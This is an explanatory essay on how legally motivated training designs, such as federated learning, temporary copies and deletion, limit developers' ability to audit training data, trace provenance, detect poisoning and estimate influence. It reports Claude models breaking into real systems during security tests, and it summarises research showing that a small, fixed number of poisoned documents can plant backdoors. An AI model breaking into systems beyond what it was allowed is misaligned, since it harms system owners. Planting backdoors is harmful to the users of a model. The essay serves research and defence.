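# How training designs adopted for legal compliance limit developers' inspection of their own data

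## What do developers inspect, and which designs get in the way?

Training data are the text, images and other records from which a machine-learning model learns. Developers usually collect these data on their own servers, keep them, and go back to them when a model behaves unexpectedly. Some developers instead train on data that stay with phone users or hospitals, copy works briefly and discard the copies, or delete a dataset once training ends. Designs like these can reduce a developer's exposure to privacy or copyright law, but they can also leave the developer unable to check what its model learned from.

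OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a good idea of what such checking involves. The company's models had begun mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff looked at the answers that users were receiving. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. They then compared answers from the training process that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. One reward signal, an automatic score that training uses to favour some answers over others, gave the creature versions higher marks in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Last came a plain text search. The fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, held many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in them, and further digging turned up raccoons,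 trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

The reward signal was the root cause of the habit, and the training examples mostly carried it from one model to the next. If OpenAI had already deleted the fine-tuning data, it would probably still have found the faulty reward by generating new answers and scoring them. But it would have had much more trouble discovering that the habit had already entered the next model's training set.

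Training data appears to have caused odd behaviour in a model at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", an invented chicken producer, as if the firm had a hand in its training. The name came from a fictional scenario in an Anthropic research paper. Anthropic believes the behaviour came from about 150,000 published transcripts from that paper, which had entered the training data without the instructions that explained the fiction. The evidence is circumstantial, since the behaviour appeared mostly when a prompt used the experiment's own formatting or asked about animal welfare. Staff could have traced such a distinctive name to the paper without the dataset, but they would have needed the data to find out how many transcripts it contained and that the instructions were missing.

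During the same round of testing, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that open a conversation). It thought the omission partly explained why early versions obeyed such prompts. A list of the training files would be enough to expose a gap like that, without anyone having to read the text.

### From web page to weights

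Most developers say little about how a document becomes part of a model. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of language models.

Collection starts with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. At this stage, a developer can inspect each page as it was when crawled, along with its address and crawl date.

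Cleaning removes about 96% of the documents. Filters throw out spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length and pages not in English, which leaves 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact duplicates cuts the pool to 12.8 billion, removing near-duplicates cuts it to 9.8 billion, and trimming passages that recur across pages cuts it to 9.7 billion. A developer can check what each filter removed if someone kept the rejected documents. Even this very open pipeline loses some information. When several sites carry nearly the same page, the software keeps the most recently crawled version, so the source record names only one of the hosts. The team then sorts the pool by topic and quality and repeats the best documents up to seven times, so anyone who audits only the pool will misjudge how often the model trained on a given page.

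The next step is tokenisation, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. The step is reversible, so a tokenised file can be turned back into readable text. Tokenisation can also introduce bugs. *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated bug in phone keyboard software that joined the first two words of some sentences into a single token, such as "Good day", which the model then treated as an unknown word. An engineer would notice the rate of unknown words jump. Reading a few of those words would immediately reveal the problem, but the engineer could do that only if the data were on a server, not on other people's phones.

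Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The Olmo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model repeatedly tries to predict the next token of a text. After each batch of text, the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction. The software applies the change and usually overwrites the gradient with the next one. The log of the run remains, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. Ettinger and colleagues released theirs, together with the training mix of nearly six trillion tokens, though that mix is a reconstruction of what the software sampled during the runs.

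Fine-tuning continues training on smaller, chosen datasets, such as model answers to typical requests. Developers use much of it for alignment, which means getting the model to behave as they intend, for example by being helpful and refusing dangerous requests. The data often include model-written answers and their scores, so a full inspection has to cover the scores too, as the goblin case showed.

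Training ends with the finished parameters, or weights. A developer can question the model and examine its internal activity, but the weights contain no list of the documents that shaped them.

### Four kinds of inspection

A training-data audit is a systematic check of what a training set contains, including errors, unlawful material and harmful patterns. It needs the raw text, or at least samples of it. Augenstein and colleagues list six jobs for which engineers normally open the data:

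- checking random examples before training
- looking at the examples a model gets wrong
- identifying unknown words or categories
- finding out why a model serves some group of users badly
- labelling examples by hand
- spotting groups that the training set lacks

In two of these, the engineer chooses which examples to inspect based on a fault that someone has already noticed. An audit before training cannot fully replace this, because nobody knows yet which fault to look for.

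Provenance tracing establishes where a piece of data came from, how it changed and which models used it. It relies mainly on source records (addresses, dates, file fingerprints and a log of each processing step). Tracing a model's answer back to its training data also requires the text of that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from an earlier Olmo model and finds word-for-word matches in the model's full training data, 3.2 billion documents in one case. A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the tool uses an index that sorts the text from every starting position into alphabetical order. For most pretraining documents, the user can click through to the original web address. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model may not have learned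 it from any of those shown.

Poisoning means inserting data or model updates into training so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups the defences by when they act. Some filter the samples before training, and others select reliable samples or limit the effect of bad ones during training. The rest are applied to the finished model using a small set of data known to be clean, and they are the only defences developers can still use after losing the training set.

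Poisoned documents are hard to find even when developers have the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned documents worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. The poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows, so a random sample of a given size is less likely to contain any poisoned documents. Developers then have to search the whole dataset, or return to it with a suspicion about what the trigger looks like.

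Influence analysis estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, ask how the behaviour would change if someone removed those examples from the training set or added others. The most direct way to find out is to retrain many times without those examples. One such method trains more than 100,000 small networks on different subsets of the data, which is infeasible for a large language model. Methods that compare gradients need less compute, but they still require a gradient for every training sequence, and computing those after training takes about as much compute as pretraining did. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes in its survey of the field that other methods follow the model through its intermediate checkpoints.

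Influence analysis is the most demanding of the four because the developer must be able to return to the data, perhaps years later. Saving compressed gradients during training would avoid a second pass over the data, but Cheng and colleagues estimate that this would take roughly a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of storage for 60 billion sequences. Even then, if the text is no longer available, the developer may find that a document has a high score but be unable to read it.

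### Where the designs interfere

In federated training, each data holder, called a client, keeps its data, uses it to compute an update to the model, and sends that update to a coordinating server. The server combines the updates into a shared model, and some systems add cryptography that hides each client's update.

On-device training, in the strict sense, adapts a copy of the model on a user's phone or computer and leaves the result there. The developer receives neither the data nor a model update, and any fault stays on that device.

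A developer that uses temporary copies fetches works for training and deletes the copies soon afterwards. It may keep a manifest, which records sources, dates and file fingerprints but does not contain the works.

Deletion removes stored data, either a whole dataset or one person's records. The model trained on that data often remains in use.

The table takes the position of the team in the goblin case, which starts asking questions once the model is already in use.

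| Design | Training-data audit | Provenance tracing | Poisoning detection | Influence analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated training | Blocked | Blocked for documents; the developer may know which clients took part | Harder: updates at most, no examples | Harder: may score clients, cannot score documents |
| On-device training | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Temporary copies | Blocked, apart from results saved earlier | Left intact for sources if a manifest exists, otherwise blocked | Harder: tests on the finished model only | Blocked, unless the developer can fetch identical text again |
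| Deletion | Blocked for the deleted data, left intact for the rest | Left intact for sources if the records survive | Harder: tests on the finished model only | Blocked for the deleted data, unless gradients survive |

These entries describe each design in its basic form, and engineers have proposed ways to make nearly all of them less restrictive. In the temporary-copy row, the limits also depend heavily on how long the developer keeps the copy. A developer that holds a copy for a month can run a thorough audit in that time, while one that streams a work through memory during training has to decide in advance what to look for.

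Developers can lack access to data in different ways, and the remedies differ too. Under federated training, the developer never sees the data and cannot gain access on its own, because the clients hold the records and may alter or erase them at any time. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) adds that a server has difficulty verifying even the work that clients do for it.

A developer that saw data before discarding them is better placed, because it still has whatever measurements it made and the originals may still exist elsewhere. For example, most of the pages rejected for Olmo 3 are still in Common Crawl.

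Developers also hold some data that few of their staff may open. *Privacy Engineering* (2026) describes secure research environments that forbid bulk extraction and permit only computations for an approved project. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024) discusses analysts who may query a dataset only through an interface that adds noise to protect individuals. These analysts cannot tell which queries to run because they have not seen the data, and looking for outliers, often the whole point of an audit, is incompatible with this protection. Such restrictions are a real obstacle in daily work, but the data still exist, and the developer can authorise someone to open them after an incident. Companies and critics sometimes say that the developer "cannot see" the data in all of these situations, which makes restricted access sound worse than it is and deletion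 sound less serious.

The technical literature only partly supports reading a legal strategy into these designs. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) ties the short life of updates in federated learning to data minimisation, the legal principle that personal data should be limited to what the purpose requires. *Federated Learning* (2025), a textbook, gives other reasons: cheap, widely available devices can do the computing, models can adapt to each user, and the system should better withstand attacks, including poisoning. (The last reason is hard to square with the table, since the server has no examples to check.) According to Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, researchers have long trimmed their datasets to save money or improve performance, and methods such as federated learning are seldom presented as legal compliance. Cheng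 and colleagues list competitive advantage as well as legal liability among the reasons AI companies keep training data private. A developer may have several of these motives at once, so its choice of design is weak evidence of a legal motive unless it has said that the law was the reason.

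## What does the law ask developers to withhold, delete or record?

Very few laws specify a training design. Privacy and copyright statutes set conditions for using personal data and copying works, and developers choose designs that meet those conditions with tradeoffs they can accept. A law requires a design when it leaves no lawful alternative. It rewards a design when the design reduces liability or makes another legal test easier to pass. In other cases, it may only permit the design. A requirement is much stronger evidence than a reward that a developer chose a design for legal reasons.

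### Rules that favour seeing or keeping less

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers almost anything a developer does with personal data, including collecting, storing and training on them. Personal data include much more than names. Staab and colleagues give IP addresses, cookies and records of online behaviour as examples. A large scrape of the web will therefore almost certainly contain personal data.

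Article 5 of the GDPR sets out two relevant principles. Data minimisation limits developers to the personal data "necessary" for their stated purpose, and storage limitation lets them keep those data only as long as that purpose requires. A developer that collects chat logs for fine-tuning and records no other purpose has little basis for keeping them once fine-tuning is done. If it named safety checks as a purpose from the start, it can argue for keeping some of the logs, but it must still show that the checks need personal data. Breaching either principle can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's privacy law has a comparable test that expressly covers retention.

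Article 17 lets people demand erasure in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent on which the developer relied. Exceptions include data that the developer needs to defend a legal claim. Article 25 requires developers to build data protection principles into a system from the start, which is known as data protection by design. The article gives pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as an example but does not prescribe a particular technology.

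Article 11 of the GDPR reduces an organisation's duties when it cannot identify the people in its data. An organisation that has no need to identify people does not have to keep extra information merely to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify a person, that person's rights to access, correction and erasure mostly do not apply, unless they provide the information needed to identify them.

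In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds most hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. They must make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the minimum patient data necessary, with exceptions such as sharing records for treatment. De-identified data fall outside the rule. One accepted way to de-identify data is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates about a patient more precise than the year. This exemption is a strong incentive to remove these details, but a developer left with only the year cannot check whether a scanner fault in a particular month spoiled part of the training set.

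Copyright law restricts copying itself, but Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 Information Society Directive exempts temporary copies that are "transient or incidental" and an essential part of a technological process. Their sole purpose must be to enable a lawful use of the work or its transmission through a network, and they must have no independent economic significance. Lawyers dispute whether training a commercial model can meet these conditions. In the 2009 *Infopaq* case, about a Danish service that scanned newspaper articles for search terms, the EU's Court of Justice held that a transient copy must be deleted automatically once it is no longer needed for the process. An engineer who keeps a copy to examine later would therefore lose the exemption.

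The EU's 2019 copyright directive is more permissive. Article 4 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightholder has opted out. They may keep the copies "for as long as is necessary for the purposes of text and data mining". Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a broader exception, which rightholders cannot opt out of. These bodies may keep copies securely for research, "including for the verification of research results". A university laboratory can rely on that wording to keep training copies for checking its findings. A company relying on Article 4 would have to argue that auditing a model after release still counts as mining, which the directive leaves unclear.

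American developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. If the defence fails, section 503 of the US Copyright Act allows a court to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies in its final judgment. Parties can also agree to destruction, as Anthropic and a group of authors did when they settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. It accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under a 2021 order, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data it had collected illegally from children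 under 13 and to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

In 2023, the FTC brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The agency faulted the company for using poor-quality images and failing to test the system's accuracy. Rite Aid had to delete the images and the models derived from them, partly because it had not checked its data properly.

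If a company deletes both the model and the data, nobody can inspect either, but no model remains in use that needs explaining. An order to delete only the data is worse for inspection, because the model stays in use after the data that could help explain it is gone.

### Rules that require knowledge or records

The GDPR also has an accountability principle, which requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Most must keep records of their purposes, the categories of data they use, who receives the data and, where possible, when they plan to erase them. These records describe the data but don't contain them, so a developer could keep complete records and still not know why its model keeps mentioning a particular subject.

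The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers to document the origin and preparation of their training data, examine the data for harmful biases and identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A developer probably could not establish this unless someone had examined the data, or at least good statistics about them. Article 15 requires these systems to be resilient against attacks, with measures, where appropriate, to prevent and detect the poisoning of training data.

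Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, mainly so that people can trace how a system behaves in use. It does not clearly require a log of training. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs for each round of federated training and lists Article 12 among the expectations that such proofs could help to meet, though the paper states that this list is not a legal assessment.

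Other articles of the Act require the developer to keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and allow authorities to demand access to the training datasets where they need it. But the Act does not expressly require the developer to keep the datasets for those ten years. An authority might therefore ask for data that the developer lawfully deleted or never held.

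Article 53 sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. They must write technical documentation and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, covers the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains. A developer could fill in most of the template from source records, so one that had logged the domains could delete every page after training and still comply. The summary gives outsiders some idea of the sources, but it would not help anyone find a poisoned page.

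Litigation creates a separate duty to preserve relevant evidence, which in US federal courts begins once a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the party fails to take reasonable steps and electronic records are permanently lost, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Routine deletion that was lawful may therefore become unlawful once a dispute is foreseeable. The duty can also conflict with privacy promises, as when a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

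### When the duties apply

Most of the high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and George and colleagues give the same dates for the high-risk duties.

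| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation and public training summary for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Permission to use sensitive data for bias checks (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| Documentation and summary for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 10, 12 and 15 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
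| Articles 10, 12 and 15 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit of a type and model was lawfully on sale before that date, later units of the same design are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

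The harmonised standards for high-risk systems are still late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research last updated its briefing *AI Act* (2025). Developers therefore have no official standard for how much they need to know about data they cannot see.

Article 4a is new in the 2026 text, though it mostly moves and widens an existing permission. It lets developers use sensitive data, including health data, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. Developers must record why they needed the data and may not give other parties access to it. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This prevents anyone from repeating the inspection later on the same data, unless the developer can keep the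 data on another legal ground.

A separate bill would change the GDPR itself, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member governments had agreed a negotiating position. The German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that their text would expressly allow developers to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not need consent, when they process personal data to develop or run AI. Many developers already rely on it, though its use for training is contested. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027.

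### Which designs does the law require?

| Design | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Federated training | Rewarded under privacy law; no general rule requires it |
| On-device training | Rewarded under privacy law; no general rule requires it |
| Temporary copies | Rewarded under the EU's 2001 exception, which longer-lived copies lose; merely permitted under the 2019 exceptions, which allow longer retention |
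| Deletion of a dataset | Required by an order, or for personal data when no lawful purpose remains; otherwise permitted, unless there is a duty to preserve the data |
| Deletion of one person's records | Required after a valid request, with exceptions |

Deletion is the only design here that the law regularly requires, and that requirement depends on timing and purpose. A company that says privacy law "forced" it to use federated training is probably overstating. The AI Act comes closest to endorsing federated training in recital 69, which mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data as one way to protect privacy. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties. A hospital or an ethics committee may still insist on federated training as a condition of taking part, in which case the developer's duty comes from an agreement.

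### Does federated learning bring compliance by itself?

In *Federated Learning* (2025), Matteo Johannes Bürgler makes a good case that the method helps with GDPR compliance. Raw data are not sent to a central store, so nobody can intercept them in transit or steal them from there. There are fewer copies, and someone is less likely to combine the data for an unrelated purpose. This makes it easier for an organisation to argue that its legitimate interest outweighs the risk to individuals, or that training is compatible with the purpose for which it first collected the data. George and colleagues note that data-protection authorities in the EU, Spain and the UK also acknowledge the benefit for data minimisation.

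But the GDPR still applies to the training on each client. A hospital needs a legal ground for using patient records even if they never leave the building. It also has to minimise the data it uses. Federated learning does not fix the problem if the hospital trains on every field of every record when the model needs only an X-ray and a diagnosis. Staab and colleagues add that the method covers only training data. A patient's scan may still go to an outside server when a doctor uses the finished model. They also find that practitioners are unsure whether established techniques such as federated learning meet the legal duty.

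The coordinating company may still be responsible for personal data it never sees. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing personal data without having access to them. A company that designs the training task and decides its purpose may well be jointly responsible too. The updates it receives, and even the finished model, can count as personal data if someone could use them to identify people. Developers can reduce this risk with secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates, but this also leaves them less to inspect.

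Bürgler argues that federated learning makes the history of the data easier to trace, because the data stay where they are. This is true for a participating hospital, which knows where its own records came from, but the coordinating company may know only that the hospital took part. Federated learning also makes erasure harder, since many methods for removing a person's influence from a model need the original data or a detailed training history.

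The AI Act is a bigger obstacle. Bürgler concludes that developers would have to judge data quality and bias indirectly, and that it is unclear whether this would satisfy Article 10. Clients could calculate error rates for different groups and combine them cryptographically. Developers could also train the model to make its worst result across clients as good as possible. This can protect a neglected group, but it doesn't correct errors in the data.

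Testing the model during training also adds to power use, because in common setups the clients wait while the server tests each new version. Bürgler cites an estimate that this idle time accounts for about 31% of total power use. If encryption prevents the server from running the test, the clients have to do it, and the developer has to trust their results while remaining responsible for the model. Bürgler suggests that regulators may need to interpret the Act flexibly or write separate rules for federated learning, which implies that the method does not ensure compliance by itself.

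### A hospital consortium

Suppose ten European hospitals set up a company to train a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, and the company plans to sell it as a diagnostic device. The duties of a high-risk developer then fall mainly on the company. Software of this kind normally needs approval from an outside body under EU medical-device law, so Articles 10, 12 and 15 would apply from 2 August 2028. (Bürgler places healthcare under Annex III, which has the earlier date. That fits a system for emergency triage, but not this one.)

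That date could become less important. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to take AI medical devices out of the high-risk requirements, while keeping the power to add specific rules later. The July 2026 regulation did not take them out, but it requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product law already protects people well enough to limit some AI Act duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects legislators to settle the overlap mainly in the coming revision of medical-device law. A consortium starting now would be unwise to plan on an exemption.

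Each hospital finds a legal ground for using health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. To comply with data minimisation, it selects the X-ray, the diagnosis, the patient's age and sex, and the type of scanner, and leaves out addresses and unrelated medical history. The X-rays stay in the hospital, and secure aggregation hides each hospital's model update from the company.

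The company must then show that data it has never seen are sound. It could ask the hospitals to do much of the work:

| What the company must show | What the hospitals can do | What the company may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Log scanners, dates and selection rules | A careless or false log |
| Few errors | Have radiologists re-read a random sample | Hospitals that apply different labelling rules |
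| Representative data | Report patient numbers by age, sex and scanner | The same patient counted at two hospitals |
| No harmful bias | Measure error rates for each group | The reason for a difference between groups |
| Resistance to poisoning | Follow agreed limits on updates | A harmful update that stays within the limits |

Inconsistent labelling can go unnoticed when each hospital reviews only its own data. For example, seven hospitals might record "pneumonia" when a radiologist suspects it, while three do so only after a laboratory test. Each local review would find very few errors, because each hospital has followed its own rule consistently. The model would learn from a mixture of the two rules, and its accuracy would differ between hospitals for no obvious reason. Someone who could compare 50 X-rays from each hospital, with their labels and test results, would have a good chance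 of spotting the problem.

The GDPR can allow such a comparison because data minimisation is a test of necessity. The company could document that local checks had failed to explain the difference, then ask for a small pseudonymised sample. It would need a legal ground, strict limits on access and a date for deletion. If it relied on Article 4a to look for bias, however, each hospital's sample would probably have to stay inside that hospital because of the ban on access by other parties. The company might therefore be able to compare labels centrally but have to leave the bias checks to the hospitals.

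This comparison would still be needed if hospitals used cryptographic proofs. Under the system that George and colleagues propose, a hospital could prove that its contribution reached an agreed quality level on its own data, and an auditor could check the proof later without seeing patient records. But the proof would not show that the data were genuine or representative. In the pneumonia example, a model that fitted a hospital's labels well could pass even if the labels followed the wrong rule. George and colleagues suggest that hospitals register a cryptographic commitment to their datasets when they join, so that later proofs refer to the same data. They also point out that a proof alone does not make a deployment lawful.

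The agreement between the hospitals and the company therefore matters as much as the technology. Clinical records change as doctors correct them, so each hospital should keep a fixed list of the images and labels it used, for a stated period. Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended, requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers of tools, services or components to agree in writing on information, technical access and assistance. A hospital that computes updates probably counts as a supplier, although the article does not mention data holders. The agreement should also cover hospitals that leave, because the company could otherwise be responsible for a model with no right to ask for another look at the data behind it.

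## What can training data reveal that the finished model cannot?

If engineers at the company in the pneumonia example could learn just as much by testing the finished model, they would lose very little under a design that hides or deletes training data. In the published cases, tests usually expose a fault first, and the data then help engineers find where it came from and check whether the next training set contains it too. Engineers may also find a backdoor by examining the data when no test has triggered it. It is less clear how likely this is, because the methods for analysing training data miss a lot.

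### Screening the text

Content-screening software checks every training example and removes suspect ones or passes them to a person. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that the leading systems rely mainly on moderation classifiers, which sort text into categories their designers chose in advance. This works well enough for threats or sexual content, but it would not have caught the goblins.

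Screening is also hard to get right the first time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this while preparing files for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in that set. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

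Those transcripts recorded what models did, and only some came from training. But a developer screening training text would face the same problem. Anthropic could correct its first search because it still had the files the search had missed.

### Matching answers to documents

A developer who gets a strange answer from a model can search for its wording with OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI run on 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. For each word of the answer, the tool finds the longest run of text that starts there and also occurs in the training data. This takes only one lookup per word because the index is in alphabetical order, so the best match is next to where the answer's own text would go. The tool then drops any run that lies inside a longer one and keeps the rarest (about 23 for a typical answer of 450 tokens). For each of these, it fetches up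 to ten documents and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the conversation.

In one test, an Olmo model solved a mathematics competition problem. A line of its working, which calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised that step instead of calculating it, and nobody could tell which from the correct answer alone.

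Other matches are less informative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example in which an answer about the singer Celine Dion matches fragments such as "Her career took off when she won the 1988", which many biographies could contain. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of the top document for each answer on a scale from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

The method also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match in two. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source. So a failed search is weak evidence that a model did not learn from a document. A developer also cannot delete the text and keep only the index, because each lookup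 compares the answer with the training text.

### Estimating influence

Because it is infeasible to retrain a large language model without each example in turn, researchers use calculus to estimate an example's influence.

Suppose training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight, $\varepsilon$. The best parameters shift slightly, to the point where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

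$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The sum becomes $H$ times the rate at which the parameters move, where $H$ is the Hessian, a grid of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. The other term becomes the gradient of the loss on $z$. Rearranging gives

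$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Usually the developer cares about some quantity $f$ that depends on the parameters, such as the probability that the model writes "goblin". By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example starts with a weight of $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_f(z)/n$. (Some papers leave out the minus sign in the formula because they define influence as the effect of taking weight away.)

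A model with a single parameter $\theta$, fitted to 1, 2 and 9 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, estimates their mean, 4. The Hessian is 1. If $f$ is the estimate itself, its gradient is also 1. The gradient of the loss on the example 9 is $4-9=-5$, so the influence of that example is $-1\times1\times(-5)=5$. Since it is one of the three examples, removing it should change the estimate by $-5/3$, or about $-1.67$. The true change is $-2.5$, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

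The estimate has the right direction but is a third too small, because the formula assumes that the curvature stays the same. Removing one of three examples removes a third of the curvature, and dividing $-1.67$ by the remaining two-thirds gives the correct value, $-2.5$. With a thousand numbers, the error would be only 0.1%.

The engineer needs the 9 to calculate any of this. The finished model is just the number 4. A dataset of 4, 4 and 4 would have produced the same model, but removing an example from that dataset would change nothing. Knowing which website the 9 came from would not help either, because the gradient comes from the example itself. The engineer must still have the example or have saved its gradient before deleting it.

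### Does it work on language models?

The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks usually break this assumption, and that with the standard mathematical fixes, the formula no longer estimates quite the same thing. The Hessian would also have 49 quintillion entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so researchers approximate it. The crudest methods leave it out and only compare gradients.

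Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammatical pattern, such as "there are few cars", and trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences their filter had flagged as containing it. For test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring training examples contained the pattern. For "there are few cars", up to 86% of them did. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%.

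The results for facts were also weak. For a question about the capital of France, for example, the test was whether a sentence mentioned both Paris and France. Such sentences made up at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring ones. In models trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the highest-scoring sentences named only one of the two. Some of these may still have helped the model, just as "the boy hurt his knee" may have helped it with "the boy hurt himself". But an engineer trying to trace a false claim to its source would have to read many irrelevant sentences.

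Tracing a fact the model has learned back to its training documents is even harder when many documents contain that fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each one. With one document per fact, TRAK, a popular attribution method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them.

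Part of the problem was that only a few tokens in each document stated the fact, while the methods averaged their scores over the whole text. The usual loss also gives almost no gradient to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, and these are often the tokens that state the fact. Yu and colleagues changed the loss and counted only the top-scoring tokens, which improved the results by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and dataset. In one example, a relevant document rose from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first.

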